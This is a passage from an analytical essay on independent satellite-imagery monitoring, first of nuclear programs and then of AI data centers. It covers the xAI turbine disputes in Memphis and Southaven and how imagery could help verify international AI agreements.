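A rebuilt website opened in June 2018, and participation was very uneven. At Barzah, a Syrian site that American, British and French forces had bombed, a single user who claimed to be in high school placed nearly 30 markers. A second bombed site, near Homs, got one marker. By the time of the 2018 report, no outside expert had annotated the radar image of North Korea's test site, probably because few knew how to read radar images.

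The best result came from Shahrud, where a new user quickly spotted a fresh burn mark at what may be a stand for testing rocket engines. The center thought the small area covered by the image had helped. The small area also made the test easier, because the center had cropped the image around the place where analysts had found an earlier burn.

The center's own researchers, not the volunteers, located Kangson, the project's most famous result. The researchers shared images of the complex on the website, where users labeled features such as the entrance and the monuments. Kangson drew the most traffic of any site because it was in the news. Volunteers look at the sites that are in the news, which are not necessarily the ones where an analysis most needs checking.

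Sometimes the crowd could not check the evidence. Hanham and colleagues reported that radar images from Airbus indicated Russia had painted the roofs of missile shelters in Kaliningrad with radar-reflecting material. The images had not cleared export controls, so the crowd did not see them before the report came out.

Geo4Nonpro ended in 2020, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Geo4Nonpro Project* (2020), though the center hoped to host the website again. *Power of the People*, a paper on using crowds in official nuclear inspections, notes that a crowd can do a lot of varied work quickly but that this raises questions about validity. Geo4Nonpro didn't really answer those questions, because several of its sites had few contributors.

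### Abadeh: the right site, the wrong hillside

In September 2019 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, showed images of a site near Abadeh, in central Iran, and said Iran had carried out nuclear weapons experiments there. Iran had razed the buildings that July. Netanyahu's information came from Iran's "nuclear archive," a large collection of documents that Israel had seized in 2018.

On August 28, 2020, the Institute identified the site as Marivan, a place the IAEA had been asking about for years (Albright, Burkhard and Pabian, 2020). The Institute had just obtained slides from the archive with photographs of a test from around 2003. The analysts matched the hills in three photographs to the terrain in Google Earth and so placed the explosion at the foot of a slope near the main buildings.

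The analysts admitted that the photographs weren't detailed enough to rule out other locations. But they also found evidence for the spot they had identified. A possible camera building stood about 40 meters from it, the same distance as in a published diagram of a similar experiment, and there was a possible cable trench.

On November 18 the Institute published *Abadeh is Marivan (Revised and Updated)*, which placed the test about 1.5 km farther northeast, at a separate site with two bunkers and an earthen ramp. The ramp has a distinctive bend that also appears in one of the photographs, which makes this match much better than one based on hills alone. The revision also put the probable camera bunker about 70 meters from the explosion point, so the earlier match at 40 meters was a coincidence. An analyst who settles on a location and then looks for a building nearby will often find one.

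The analysts also changed their view of the test's purpose. In August they thought a white box in the photographs might hold the ends of fiber-optic cables used to time an explosion. In November they concluded that it held neutron detectors, and that Iran was testing whether these would survive a blast long enough to take a measurement. Iran would need such detectors for a "cold test," a trial of a complete bomb without weapons-grade uranium.

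Some of the evidence for the second reading was already in the August report. A caption on one slide mentioned a detector behind a shield, and the analysts had quoted an IAEA report from June about shielding for neutron detectors. The Institute had obtained the photographs on August 26, two days before publishing. Waiting a few more weeks might have prevented one of the two mistakes.

The correction was fairly open. The revised version's first sentence attributes "a major revision" to new information and feedback, and the text explains both changes, though not who supplied the new information. The revised version also seems to have replaced the original at the same web address, which makes the two hard to compare. A copy of the original August text survives on a blog about biblical prophecy, under the title *Another fact about the Iranian nuclear horn (Daniel 8:4)*.

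The revision kept the main claim, that the Abadeh site was Marivan. It also put Iran closer to a cold test than the August report had, which strengthened the Institute's general case against Iran. Admitting such a mistake does a group less harm than admitting that it had overstated a threat.

Official inspectors can be slower to correct mistakes. In 2011 the IAEA reported that the test had taken place in the region of Marivan, near the Iraqi border, because it mistook the name of a project for the name of a place. In 2014 Iran offered a visit to Marivan, the wrong region. The agency corrected the mistake in 2015, four years after making it, while the Institute took less than three months.

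### Complaints about the field, and the replies

For *A fragile transparency*, Witjes and Olbrich (2017) interviewed 13 people who analyze or sell satellite images, eight of them nongovernmental analysts in the United States. They found that groups sometimes had more images than their trained staff could study. Many analysts learned on the job or from colleagues who had worked for intelligence agencies. Training has improved since then, though image companies provide some of it. For example, Airbus staff spent three days teaching the Geo4Nonpro team to read radar images.

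Witjes and Olbrich also noticed the field's focus on places that matter to US security. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* describes how this focus reinforces itself. A government's suspicion, or a tip, leads analysts to buy images of a country. Their findings reach the press and prompt calls for an investigation, which raises new questions about the same country. Al-Sayed (2024) goes further, arguing in *Citizen Monitoring and the Entrenchment of the Nuclear Order* that such work helps legitimize the most powerful states. *The Economist* had predicted nearly the opposite in 2021, that competition among American, European, Chinese and Russian image sellers would expose everyone.

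Geo4Nonpro's list of sites partly supports the critics. Of its 21 entries, six are in North Korea and four in Russia, and none is in the United States, Britain, France or Israel. But the list also includes sites in India, Japan and Brazil, which are not American adversaries. Other groups have spread their attention more widely. FAS counts American warheads, and Open Nuclear Network studied the test site in Nevada.

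Analysts defend the work on democratic grounds. One told Witjes and Olbrich that without such information, society "can't have much of a say" and officials with access to secrets decide everything. This is a good argument for having independent analysts, but it doesn't justify their choice of which countries they study, because people in Britain and France also live under nuclear-armed governments and have the same need for information.

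Funding is another worry, because a group that wants regular images of one place usually needs a sponsor or a special deal with a seller, and the sponsor or seller may have its own interests. Analysts who can afford only archived images must choose from what large customers ordered. In 2014, DigitalGlobe got about 60% of its revenue from government contracts, which gave the US government a lot of influence over which places the company's satellites photographed.

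Dependence on governments for leads is harder to fix. In *Renewed Activity at the Sanjarian and Golab Dareh Amad Sites*, Albright and Faragasso (2024) reported that Iran had revived work at two sites from its old weapons program. They attributed the information to anonymous Western intelligence officials who had chosen to share it with the Institute. The Institute had also learned Golab Dareh's location from officials who knew the nuclear archive, as it explains in *The fourth nuclear weapons related testing site located*.

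The Institute deserves credit for saying that the leads came from officials, since readers can then allow for the officials' motives. But readers can't know what the officials left out. Images of the two sites could confirm new digging or traffic, while the claim that this activity concerned nuclear weapons would still depend largely on what the officials said.

The last complaint is that images persuade people more than they should. The Princeton workshop report observes that a picture looks like proof, whereas readers treat text as an argument they can dispute. Without the arrows and labels, most viewers would see only gray rectangles, so they are trusting whoever wrote the labels. In the Lavizan-3 affair, a photograph of an ordinary vault door made a false story more credible. Krawec's remedy is to put words like "likely" on the image itself, where a newspaper is less apt to leave them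 out.

Some people want the field to adopt common standards or even become a regulated profession. The Stanley Center for Peace and Security, an American policy organization, began work on the field's ethics in 2019. Skeptics of regulation told the Princeton workshop that variety produces unexpected discoveries and that a formal profession might exclude amateurs. The al-Hasakah case supports them, because a blog reader's comment about old East German machines helped solve it.

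### Why there is no error rate

A scored record would list every judgment a group had made, how confident the group said it was, and what turned out to be true. No group that analyzes nuclear programs is known to have published one, and outsiders can't easily build one.

The public often never learns whether an analysis was right, and it still hasn't for analyses of the Khushab reactors or Pickaxe Mountain. The cases that do get settled aren't typical, because inspectors and reporters tend to pursue the most alarming claims. Counting the famous successes and failures would therefore mainly show which cases make good stories, rather than how often analysts are right.

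Many judgments are also too vague to be proved wrong, such as the Institute's statement that it could not rule out a nuclear purpose at Behjatabad. Others are partly correct. Before North Korea's 2013 test, analysts correctly expected a test soon but mostly expected it in the wrong tunnel. At Abadeh, the Institute identified the right site, then got both the test location and the experiment wrong. A scorer could count that as one success out of three or as a success with two corrections.

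Even a carefully kept record must cover many judgments to give a good estimate of a group's accuracy. If 18 of a group's 20 settled judgments were correct, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, assuming the judgments were independent and equally difficult. Twenty reports about the same building at Yongbyon would not be independent, so they would provide much less evidence.

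A group could still start now by attaching a percentage and a deadline to each judgment, saying in advance what evidence would settle it, and leaving the original judgment on its website. Cochran did most of this in the 2006 dispute over Khushab, when he named the cooling equipment that would show which side was right.

### Who checks Epoch AI

Epoch AI publishes its formulas and the assumptions behind them, so a critic who disagrees with an assumption can change it and see how the result differs. It also publishes a spreadsheet of its errors and admits some mistakes, such as the one at Fairwater.

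SemiAnalysis sells its data center model to customers, who can compare its forecasts with events and stop paying if it does badly. This gives SemiAnalysis an incentive to be accurate, but everyone else has to take its published figures on trust. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI also aren't entirely independent, because Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis figure among the sources for its assumptions about overhead power. If both made the same mistake about overhead power, their estimates could agree and still be wrong.

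Epoch AI is a nonprofit. A January 2025 TechCrunch article, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Benchmarking Organization Criticized For Waiting To Disclose Funding from OpenAI*, described it as primarily funded by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation. The nonprofit also earns money from clients, including AI companies. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2026, mostly related to FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. The list may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000.

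The group's best-known lapse involved FrontierMath, a math benchmark. OpenAI paid for its development, but Epoch AI didn't disclose this until December 2024, when OpenAI used the problems to demonstrate its o3 model. Some of the contributing mathematicians hadn't known about the funding. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors and the public about industry funding from the outset.

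That episode shows that Epoch AI once accepted a contract that kept an AI company's role secret. It did not involve satellite images, and there is no evidence that a client has influenced an estimate of a data center. But OpenAI is also the intended user of the Stargate site in Abilene, one of the sites Epoch AI measures. It isn't clear whether such a client would want a higher or lower estimate, since a company might want to look big to investors and small to regulators.

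Epoch AI also sells data center monitoring. Its *Work with our experts* offers to watch sites for clients, including sites that aren't in its public database, and lists the EU AI Office and two investment firms as current or former clients. The income could pay for images that later benefit the public, but an investor could also learn about a site before everyone else does. According to Epoch AI's *What is Epoch*, clients of some earlier projects got private reports and the public got the underlying data. That seems a reasonable compromise if Epoch AI sticks to it.

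No outside group is known to check Epoch AI's estimates systematically, though others have occasionally assessed the same sites. The Federation of American Scientists examined several of them, but Krawec, who wrote its analysis, had worked on Epoch AI's database. SynMax's figure for what appears to be the same part of Fairwater is less than a third of Epoch AI's. Nuclear analysts would have argued publicly about a gap that large, and a critic would do well to examine it first.

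A scored record would be much easier to build for data centers than for nuclear sites, because data center owners often announce their sites' capacity eventually. An outsider could save a copy of Epoch AI's estimates today and wait for 20 owners to publish reliable figures that Epoch AI hadn't used. If 80% of the estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, about 16 of the 20 should fall within that range. With that accuracy, 12 or fewer would do so only about 3% of the time, so such a result would suggest that the stated margin is too narrow.

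## What happens after an analysis is published

A published analysis can prompt an inspection, let officials discuss something they were keeping secret, stop a false claim, or help one side in a political campaign. Groups like to take credit for whatever happens next, so assessing each effect means asking what would have happened if nobody had published.

### Prompting an inspection

Natanz is the usual example, but a weak one, because Iran had agreed to a visit before the Institute released its images.

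Publicity had a much bigger effect at Kumchang-ri, in North Korea, although the analysis there was wrong and became public only through a leak. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea had frozen its nuclear program in exchange for aid and better relations with the United States. Many members of Congress doubted the deal, and Senator John McCain called it "appeasement."

In 1998, American spy satellites showed North Korea building a large underground facility near Kumchang-ri. US intelligence agencies didn't know what it was for, but Lewis explains in *Overview* that the same construction unit had dug the tunnels at Yongbyon. Some analysts at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that it might be a secret reactor with a plant for extracting plutonium, which would have violated the deal. Before the agencies reached a joint judgment, someone leaked the suspicion to the *New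 York Times*, which ran the headline "North Korea Site an A-Bomb Plant, U.S. Agencies Say."

President Bill Clinton's administration ordered a review of its North Korea policy, led by William Perry, a former defense secretary, and began negotiating for access to the site at Kumchang-ri. North Korea eventually let in an American team, which found that the site was suitable for neither a reactor nor a plutonium plant. The administration later ran out of time to negotiate a missile agreement, and Lewis partly blames the months it had spent on Kumchang-ri. His explanation is plausible but hard to prove, because the missile talks could have failed for other reasons.

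Without the leak, the government might still have asked to see the site, because a hidden reactor would have been a serious violation. But it could have asked quietly, or waited until its agencies agreed. The headline attributed a suspicion held by only some analysts to "U.S. agencies," and an administration defending a controversial deal could hardly ignore it.

Outside analysts could not check the story. Ikonos didn't reach orbit until September 1999, and even a sharp image might not have helped, because everyone agreed that North Korea was digging at Kumchang-ri and the question was what the digging was for. At Lavizan-3, by contrast, the lack of any digging was strong evidence against an underground plant.

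### Stopping a false claim

Lewis presents the false story about Lavizan-3 as a similar scare that ended better, because American diplomats didn't have to interrupt the nuclear talks to investigate it. Lewis partly credits open-source research, which uses information that anyone can obtain.

Lewis wrote the rebuttal, which is a reason to discount this a little. The two cases also differed from the start, since the suspicion about Kumchang-ri came from inside the American government and the claim about Lavizan-3 came from an exile group that American officials didn't believe. Those officials would probably have kept negotiating whatever Lewis wrote.

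But the administration wanted a deal with Iran, so it had a motive to dismiss the claim. Lewis's evidence gave people a reason to accept the denial without trusting the officials who made it.

### Letting officials talk, or contradicting them

When analysts publish something a government already knows, officials can discuss it without revealing their own sources. US Strategic Command did this with the Chinese silo fields in 2021. The Pentagon might have described the fields in its annual report that November anyway, so the researchers may have brought the discussion forward by only a few months.

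Images can also contradict an official account. In March 2011, after an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, the Japanese government at first reported damage to only two reactors. DigitalGlobe sent images of the plant to several organizations, including the defense publisher Jane's, whose analyst saw clear damage to all the reactors.

Puccioni and Ashdown write in *Raising standards* that Jane's then had to decide, with a deadline approaching, whether to publish the image. Publishing it might cause panic during an evacuation, but withholding it would leave the public with an overly optimistic account.

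### The "great deception" of November 2018

In November 2018 CSIS published a detailed study of an old North Korean base for Scuds, a type of short-range missile. Trump had met Kim Jong Un in Singapore that June, and senior American officials were boasting that Kim had agreed to nuclear disarmament. David Sanger and William Broad of the *New York Times* got the first look at the study, and their article was headlined "In North Korea, Missile Bases Suggest a Great Deception."

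In *Who's Deceiving Whom?*, Pollack (2018) argued that the study contained little to support that headline. Other researchers had already identified the base, though nobody had examined it so closely in public. More importantly, Kim had been open about his plans. On January 1 he had called for the mass production of nuclear warheads and ballistic missiles, and Pollack found nothing in Kim's later joint statements with South Korea and the United States that directly contradicted that call.

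The White House and the Blue House, South Korea's presidential office, publicly rebuked the newspaper. The Blue House objected that North Korea had never promised to close the base. When asked about a great deception, Joseph Bermudez, who co-wrote the study, told *Foreign Policy* that he "wouldn't phrase it that way." He wanted the study to start a discussion about what was known.

Pollack agreed with the *Times* that Kim was not disarming. But the *Times*, in its headline, accused North Korea of deception, while Pollack blamed the Trump administration for claiming a promise that Kim hadn't made. As with the No Dong missile site, a sharper image would not have settled their disagreement.

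Pollack had a competing interest, because he worked at the Middlebury Institute, whose researchers had just published their own finds at North Korean missile bases. But he called the CSIS study "high-quality" and criticized the newspaper instead. He also objected to the same reporters' August 2017 article about a researcher's theory that North Korea relied on imported rocket engines. Pollack thought they had wrongly implied that American intelligence agencies shared this view. A spokesperson for those agencies responded that North Korea could make the engines itself.

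Some people in Seoul reportedly suspected that somebody in Washington had arranged the CSIS and Middlebury reports to disrupt plans for a summit between the two Koreas. An opinion article in *Hankyoreh*, a left-leaning South Korean newspaper, expressed some of these views. Pollack rejected the theory because both groups published such reports fairly often and, he thought, most American analysts supported the talks. His points are decent evidence about the researchers' motives, but a report can help opponents of diplomacy even if the researchers aren't among them.

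The base would have been public knowledge even if CSIS had not published, and Pollack describes no later change in policy. His main worry was that the story would reduce trust in this kind of research.

Researchers usually offer a big finding to one reporter as an exclusive, so the reporter has time to understand it. Pollack still thinks this is the best approach. But the first article influences later coverage, so a group that picks the wrong reporter may spend weeks correcting reports of things it didn't find.

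### When an accurate report does harm

A published image might help an attacker choose targets. The added risk to nuclear sites is probably small, because the governments most likely to bomb them have better satellite imagery than any think tank. An attacker without satellites would gain more. Epoch AI's free Satellite Explorer labels the power and cooling equipment at named data centers, which could save a saboteur some work. Much of that equipment is also visible in Google Earth, so removing the labels would provide only modest protection.

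Countries can also learn from published reports what to hide. In 2013, Western media used satellite images to report that a cooling line from a small reactor at Yongbyon was discharging water, a sign that the reactor was running. North Korea then tried to conceal the line, according to Puccioni and Ashdown. The concealment probably hurt outside analysts more than governments, which have other ways to tell whether a reactor is on. Data center owners can learn from Epoch AI's published method which features identify a site. They could put a screen over the fans, but they would still have to vent the heat.

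The country under observation may want the publicity. In April 2009, North Korea launched a rocket during the few minutes when WorldView-1, one of the few commercial satellites then able to take sharp images, was passing overhead. Puccioni and Ashdown suspect the timing was deliberate. A single launch is weak evidence, since weather and technical delays also affect timing, but analysts who publish such an image may be helping the country publicize its rocket.

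Governments and exile groups also use images to support their claims. The exiles behind the Lavizan-3 story illustrated it with a satellite image. In July 2014, after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine, Russia's Ministry of Defense presented images that supposedly showed Ukrainian missile launchers within range of the plane that day. Bellingcat found that the images were older than claimed and had been altered.

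Independent analysts can end up serving a campaign even when no evidence is forged. The Institute may be doing this when it follows up on sites in Iran that intelligence officials have chosen to tell it about.

### No agreed code of ethics

Government agencies have procedures for some of these problems. Their image analysts train for several months, and at least two people normally work on an analysis before it goes out. In Britain, an official committee advises journalists on stories that might affect national security. It might advise against printing an image, but it would be very unlikely to comment on whether an analyst had read the image correctly.

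Independent analysts have no comparable arrangement. In July 2019, the Stanley Foundation (now the Stanley Center) and the One Earth Future Foundation brought analysts, image sellers and journalists to Boulder, Colorado, to discuss the ethics of their work. The participants considered setting up an association whose members would review one another's analyses. They also discussed accreditation and university courses in reading high-resolution images.

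They did not produce a code. Subramaniam Vincent, a journalism ethicist at Santa Clara University who moderated the meeting, told Jane's afterward that it might not be possible to write one until the field had more experience.

The participants generally agreed that better analysis would reduce the ethical problems. It would help prevent mistakes like the Institute's estimate for the Khushab reactor, but would do much less about accurate reports that cause harm. For example, the Jane's analyst was right about Fukushima, and the press was apparently right about the cooling line at Yongbyon. Deciding whether to publish such a report means weighing the public's need to know against the likely harm, which training in image analysis doesn't teach.

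### xAI's gas turbines in Memphis

The clearest case of overhead images influencing a dispute about an AI data center concerns xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis. The local grid could not immediately supply enough electricity, so xAI brought in gas turbines in 2024. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Memphis had already exceeded the federal ozone limit for three years in a row.

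Satellite images revealed xAI's unpermitted turbines many months before the photographs from a plane that the Federation of American Scientists credits with their discovery. On August 26, 2024, Pearson, Adams, Cupples and colleagues (2024) told the county health department in *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* that xAI had installed at least 18 turbines. The signers represented local community and environmental groups, and their lawyers at the Southern Environmental Law Center had access to images from Planet.

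The lawyers had also asked the county for its records on the site. On August 1 a county attorney replied that there were no applications for a construction or operating permit. The lawyers needed both the images, which showed that the turbines were there, and the county's reply, which showed that xAI hadn't applied for permission to install them.

The letter's estimate of capacity was less accurate than its count. Photographs from the edge of the property showed that four of the turbines were 16 MW models. For the other 14, the signers relied on a news report's figure of 2.5 MW each, which apparently came from an X user's reading of satellite images. Later filings identified those 14 as 5.2 MW models, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned digest of the permit documents.

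Estimate in the letter: 4 × 16 + 14 × 2.5 = 99 MW

With the later figure: 4 × 16 + 14 × 5.2 ≈ 137 MW

As with the cooling units at Fairwater, the mistake was about the type of machine rather than the number.

The digest reproduces turbine counts that opponents of the project made from satellite images: 16 in June 2024, 27 that November and 34 in late February 2025. The Southern Environmental Law Center then commissioned a flight over the site, and photographs taken on March 31, 2025, showed 35 turbines. xAI was seeking a permit for 15 at the time.

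The photographs from the plane added only one turbine to the February count. Their main advantage was probably that anyone could understand them, because they showed rows of machines from an angle instead of small rectangles from directly above.

### Were the turbines illegal?

The images showed how many turbines there were, but the legal dispute was mainly about whether temporary turbines needed a permit at all. The Federation of American Scientists calls the 35 turbines a "clear violation" and reports that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary ones in 2024. County records don't support that account. The county had no application on file in August 2024, and the permit it granted on July 2, 2025, was for 15 permanent turbines.

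On the same day, the health department announced that it classified temporary turbines of any size as "nonroad engines," a category for movable machinery that federal law exempts from permits for stationary sources of pollution.

The opponents replied that the exemption excludes any engine covered by certain federal emission standards. The relevant standard covers turbines that use more than 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, even if they are on a trailer. According to the digest, the smallest turbines in Memphis used about 60 million. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that supported the opponents' view that large portable turbines need permits.

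By then the local case was over. The civil rights organization NAACP and a Memphis group called Young, Gifted & Green had appealed the July permit. At the request of xAI and the health department, the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal by a vote of 6 to 1 on December 15, 2025, after a seven-hour hearing, the Tri-State Defender reported. According to the digest, the board considered the appeal moot because xAI said it had removed the turbines that lacked permits. The board therefore never ruled on the exemption.

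Satellite images gave some support to xAI's statements about removing turbines. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in an image from October 19, 2025. Nearly six months later, the Shelby County Health Department's *Public Notice* (2026) announced that xAI's property affiliate had asked to reduce the number of permitted turbines from 15 to 12. The department said it intended to approve the request. The matching number suggests that the satellite count was right.

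It is less clear that the photographs caused xAI to remove the other turbines. The Federation of American Scientists links the removal to public complaints. But by May 2025 xAI was also getting more electricity from the grid, with a further increase due that fall. Around May, the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, said the project had reached "full operational capacity" and that some temporary turbines would be removed, the Memphis Flyer reported. xAI might have removed them at about the same time without any pressure.

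People in Memphis would have known about the turbines even without overhead images, because a local newspaper had published a photograph of them in August 2024. But without the overhead images, it would have been much harder to show that xAI had more than twice as many turbines as its permit application covered. That comparison gave opponents a simple argument, though it didn't persuade the county to refuse the permit.

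### The lawsuit in Mississippi

xAI built another gas plant less than ten miles away, in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2. This time, the company told the state regulator about its plans in advance. In July 2025 the regulator replied that the turbines would need no permits, because each would sit on a trailer and stay for less than 12 months, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. xAI installed 27 turbines between August and December, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW.

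The NAACP sued xAI and a subsidiary in federal court in April 2026. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) includes many images, but the turbine count didn't depend on them, because xAI's consultants had emailed the regulator about each addition. An aerial photograph from October 31, 2025, shows 18 turbines, the same number as in the emails.

The images were more useful for other parts of the case. A thermal image from the October flight shows at least nine of the 18 turbines running. Satellite images from February, March and April 2026 show at least 27 turbines still at the site. The dates matter because the court can impose a penalty of up to $124,426 for each day of a violation.

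The NAACP also described concrete pads, transformers and exhaust stacks at least as tall as a three-story building, and argued that xAI intended to use the site for the long term. A picture of what a company has built around its turbines makes it easier to challenge an email in which the company calls them "temporary."

Turbines this large are also easy to count. The plaintiffs say each one is about 100 feet long, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. Such a turbine would be about ten pixels long in one of Planet's daily images, which have a resolution of 3 m.

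The plant continued to grow after the NAACP sued. By June 2026 it had 57 turbines, according to court filings cited in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The NAACP asked the court for a preliminary injunction to stop the pollution while the case continued. In March, the state had approved a permit for 41 permanent turbines, and the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026) announced a separate challenge to that decision.

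The Justice Department then sided with xAI, asking on June 15 to join the case and have it dismissed. Mississippi's governor and the Pentagon's chief AI official supported the request, and the governor wrote to the court about "vital state and national interests." The court refused the request on October 19.

On October 30 Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines don't qualify for the exemption for "mobile sources." xAI had argued that it relied on the state regulator's advice. Brown accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" the company of the regulator's position, but said the court didn't have to follow that position, Stan reported. Her ruling doesn't decide what penalties, if any, xAI must pay.

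The NAACP could probably have sued without overhead images because it had the consultants' emails. The images gave it evidence that didn't come from xAI, which would have mattered much more if the company had told the regulator less.

The case also shows an advantage that people who monitor American data centers have over nuclear analysts. Nobody can take North Korea to court over what 38 North's analysts see at Yongbyon, but the Clean Air Act lets private citizens enforce permit rules in court even when the state and federal governments side with the polluter.

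### Official uses of data center monitoring

Officials have also used overhead images of data centers. In July 2024 the Memphis utility marked the locations of two substations for Colossus 1, one not yet built, on a Google Earth image that it made public. The Federation of American Scientists later used the marked image to identify the substations in newer images.

Epoch AI's client list includes the EU AI Office, but doesn't show what the office bought or whether the work affected a decision.

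Courts and pollution regulators may find Epoch AI's main figures, IT power and H100-equivalents, harder to use than a turbine count. Both figures are estimates with wide margins of error, and air permits limit pollution rather than computing capacity. Either side in a lawsuit can check how many turbines an image shows on a given date.

A regulator could still use an estimate of power to decide which sites to inspect. Suppose Epoch AI estimates that a data center uses 300 MW, and the local utility supplies only 150 MW. Even if the estimate is too high by a factor of 1.4, the site uses about 214 MW, so at least 64 MW must be coming from somewhere else. The regulator would have a good reason to check the site for turbines.

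## What independent monitors could verify under an AI agreement

No international body appears to have the authority to inspect AI data centers, although a county can send an inspector if it suspects a data center of running too many turbines. In the nuclear field, IAEA inspectors report to a board of governments, which can refer a country to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. If governments agreed to limit AI development today, an independent group could publish an image of a suspicious building, but nobody would be responsible for inspecting it.

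*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing agreements on AI. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include satellite surveillance. The comparison covers only technical feasibility and leaves open who would run the inspections, what would trigger a response to a violation, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

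### The job that proposals give to satellites

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how two governments such as the United States and China could check on each other when both have the means to cheat. The paper proposes mainly tracking AI chips from the factory onward "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers." Few companies make the chips, so the supply is relatively easy to watch, whereas a hidden data center may be hard to find. If governments let them in, inspectors could immediately start counting the chips at declared sites and installing cameras to check that none leave.

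*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives satellite images an even smaller role. It proposes six layers of verification, each of which could ideally confirm compliance without the others. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The paper lists satellite images only among the "less robust" supplements.

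That ranking makes sense because they mostly want to verify the code, data and models that the chips are running. Images can't help with that, but they could help check for hidden data centers.

But Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around the plan's technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. Whistleblower programs could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Commercial satellites are already in orbit and can take images without the other side's permission, so these images might matter more in the first years of an agreement than later.

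### How small a site images can reveal

Koopmanschap and Barten give the most specific estimate of the smallest data center that monitors could practically detect, at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10 MW. The computers at such a site would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but would need large cooling equipment. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a group of towers beside a small building stands out. Smaller data centers are harder to identify because their cooling equipment looks more like that of hospitals, hotels and offices.

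The main evidence for this limit comes from a test of researcher Joshua Clymer's program for detecting data centers in satellite images. The program detected every data center above 10 MW in the test sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this one analysis. Four misses are too few to establish the limit precisely. Even a program that detected every data center could also mistake other sites for data centers.

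The limit also assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Analysts recognize a site by its cooling equipment, so the detection limit depends on megawatts rather than computing capacity. At the efficiency Epoch AI expects of Google's fifth building in Omaha in 2028, 10 MW could support about 51,000 H100-equivalents, and a site with 10,000 would need only about 2 MW. Monitors could become unable to spot sites of that capacity within a few years, even if nobody hid them.

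Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, over time, better algorithms will let developers reach a given dangerous capability with less computing capacity, so governments would have to keep lowering any capacity limit they set.

### Do images reveal computing power?

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted that images could reveal much about the number of chips in a data center, their type, or the power they use. In the Federation of American Scientists' report, Krawec concedes that images don't reveal much about the type. Heim and Pilz were mostly right about the number too, because estimating it depends on knowing the type.

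Their point about power has held up less well. A year after they wrote, Epoch AI began publishing its estimates based on cooling equipment, which Krawec cites as evidence that images support broad estimates of capacity. But counting fans doesn't show how much of that capacity a site uses, which Epoch AI says is typically 60–80% on average.

Krawec's report is about sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, five to ten times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect the signature to weaken. Krawec concedes that current methods for estimating energy use are "broad and exploratory," and recommends using images to confirm construction and visible equipment rather than to measure computing.

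Heim and Pilz said satellite images had some value, though limited, and the six-layer plan that Heim later co-wrote keeps them as a supplement. Krawec's case for images would be strong if an agreement limited buildings, but most of Heim and Pilz's objections would still apply if it limited chips.

Krawec wants international organizations to use satellite images to help verify AI agreements, and points to the IAEA's imagery team as a precedent. The IAEA also has inspectors, so its team is a good precedent for using images alongside inspections but a weaker one for relying on images alone.

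Krawec also thinks images are particularly useful for less transparent countries, such as China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Epoch AI has since tested this in China.

### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a data center campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI can normally consult permits for an American site of this size. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) relied instead on commercial satellite images, Huawei's own documents and estimates of the company's chip sales.

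The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so they need more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore excluded the buildings in the northern zone, which have far fewer cooling towers than the others. That left four buildings with dense cooling equipment. The researchers estimated from the cooling units that these four could support 286 MW of IT power.

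They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what appears to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, several fans have colored "ghosts" because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment and the blades moved in between. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists three of the buildings as operating by August 18, 2026. In September, the local government announced a completion filing for the fourth building, which Epoch AI expects to start up around December 22.

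The rest of the estimate depends little on the images. Epoch AI assumed that about 76% of the racks were occupied, which brought its estimate for the three working buildings to 170 MW. That rate comes from a report on the whole Horinger development area, so Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier.

To estimate the number and type of chips, Cottier and Bye looked at what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. Their estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C performs about 0.76 times as well as an H100. The site's estimated capacity is therefore 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

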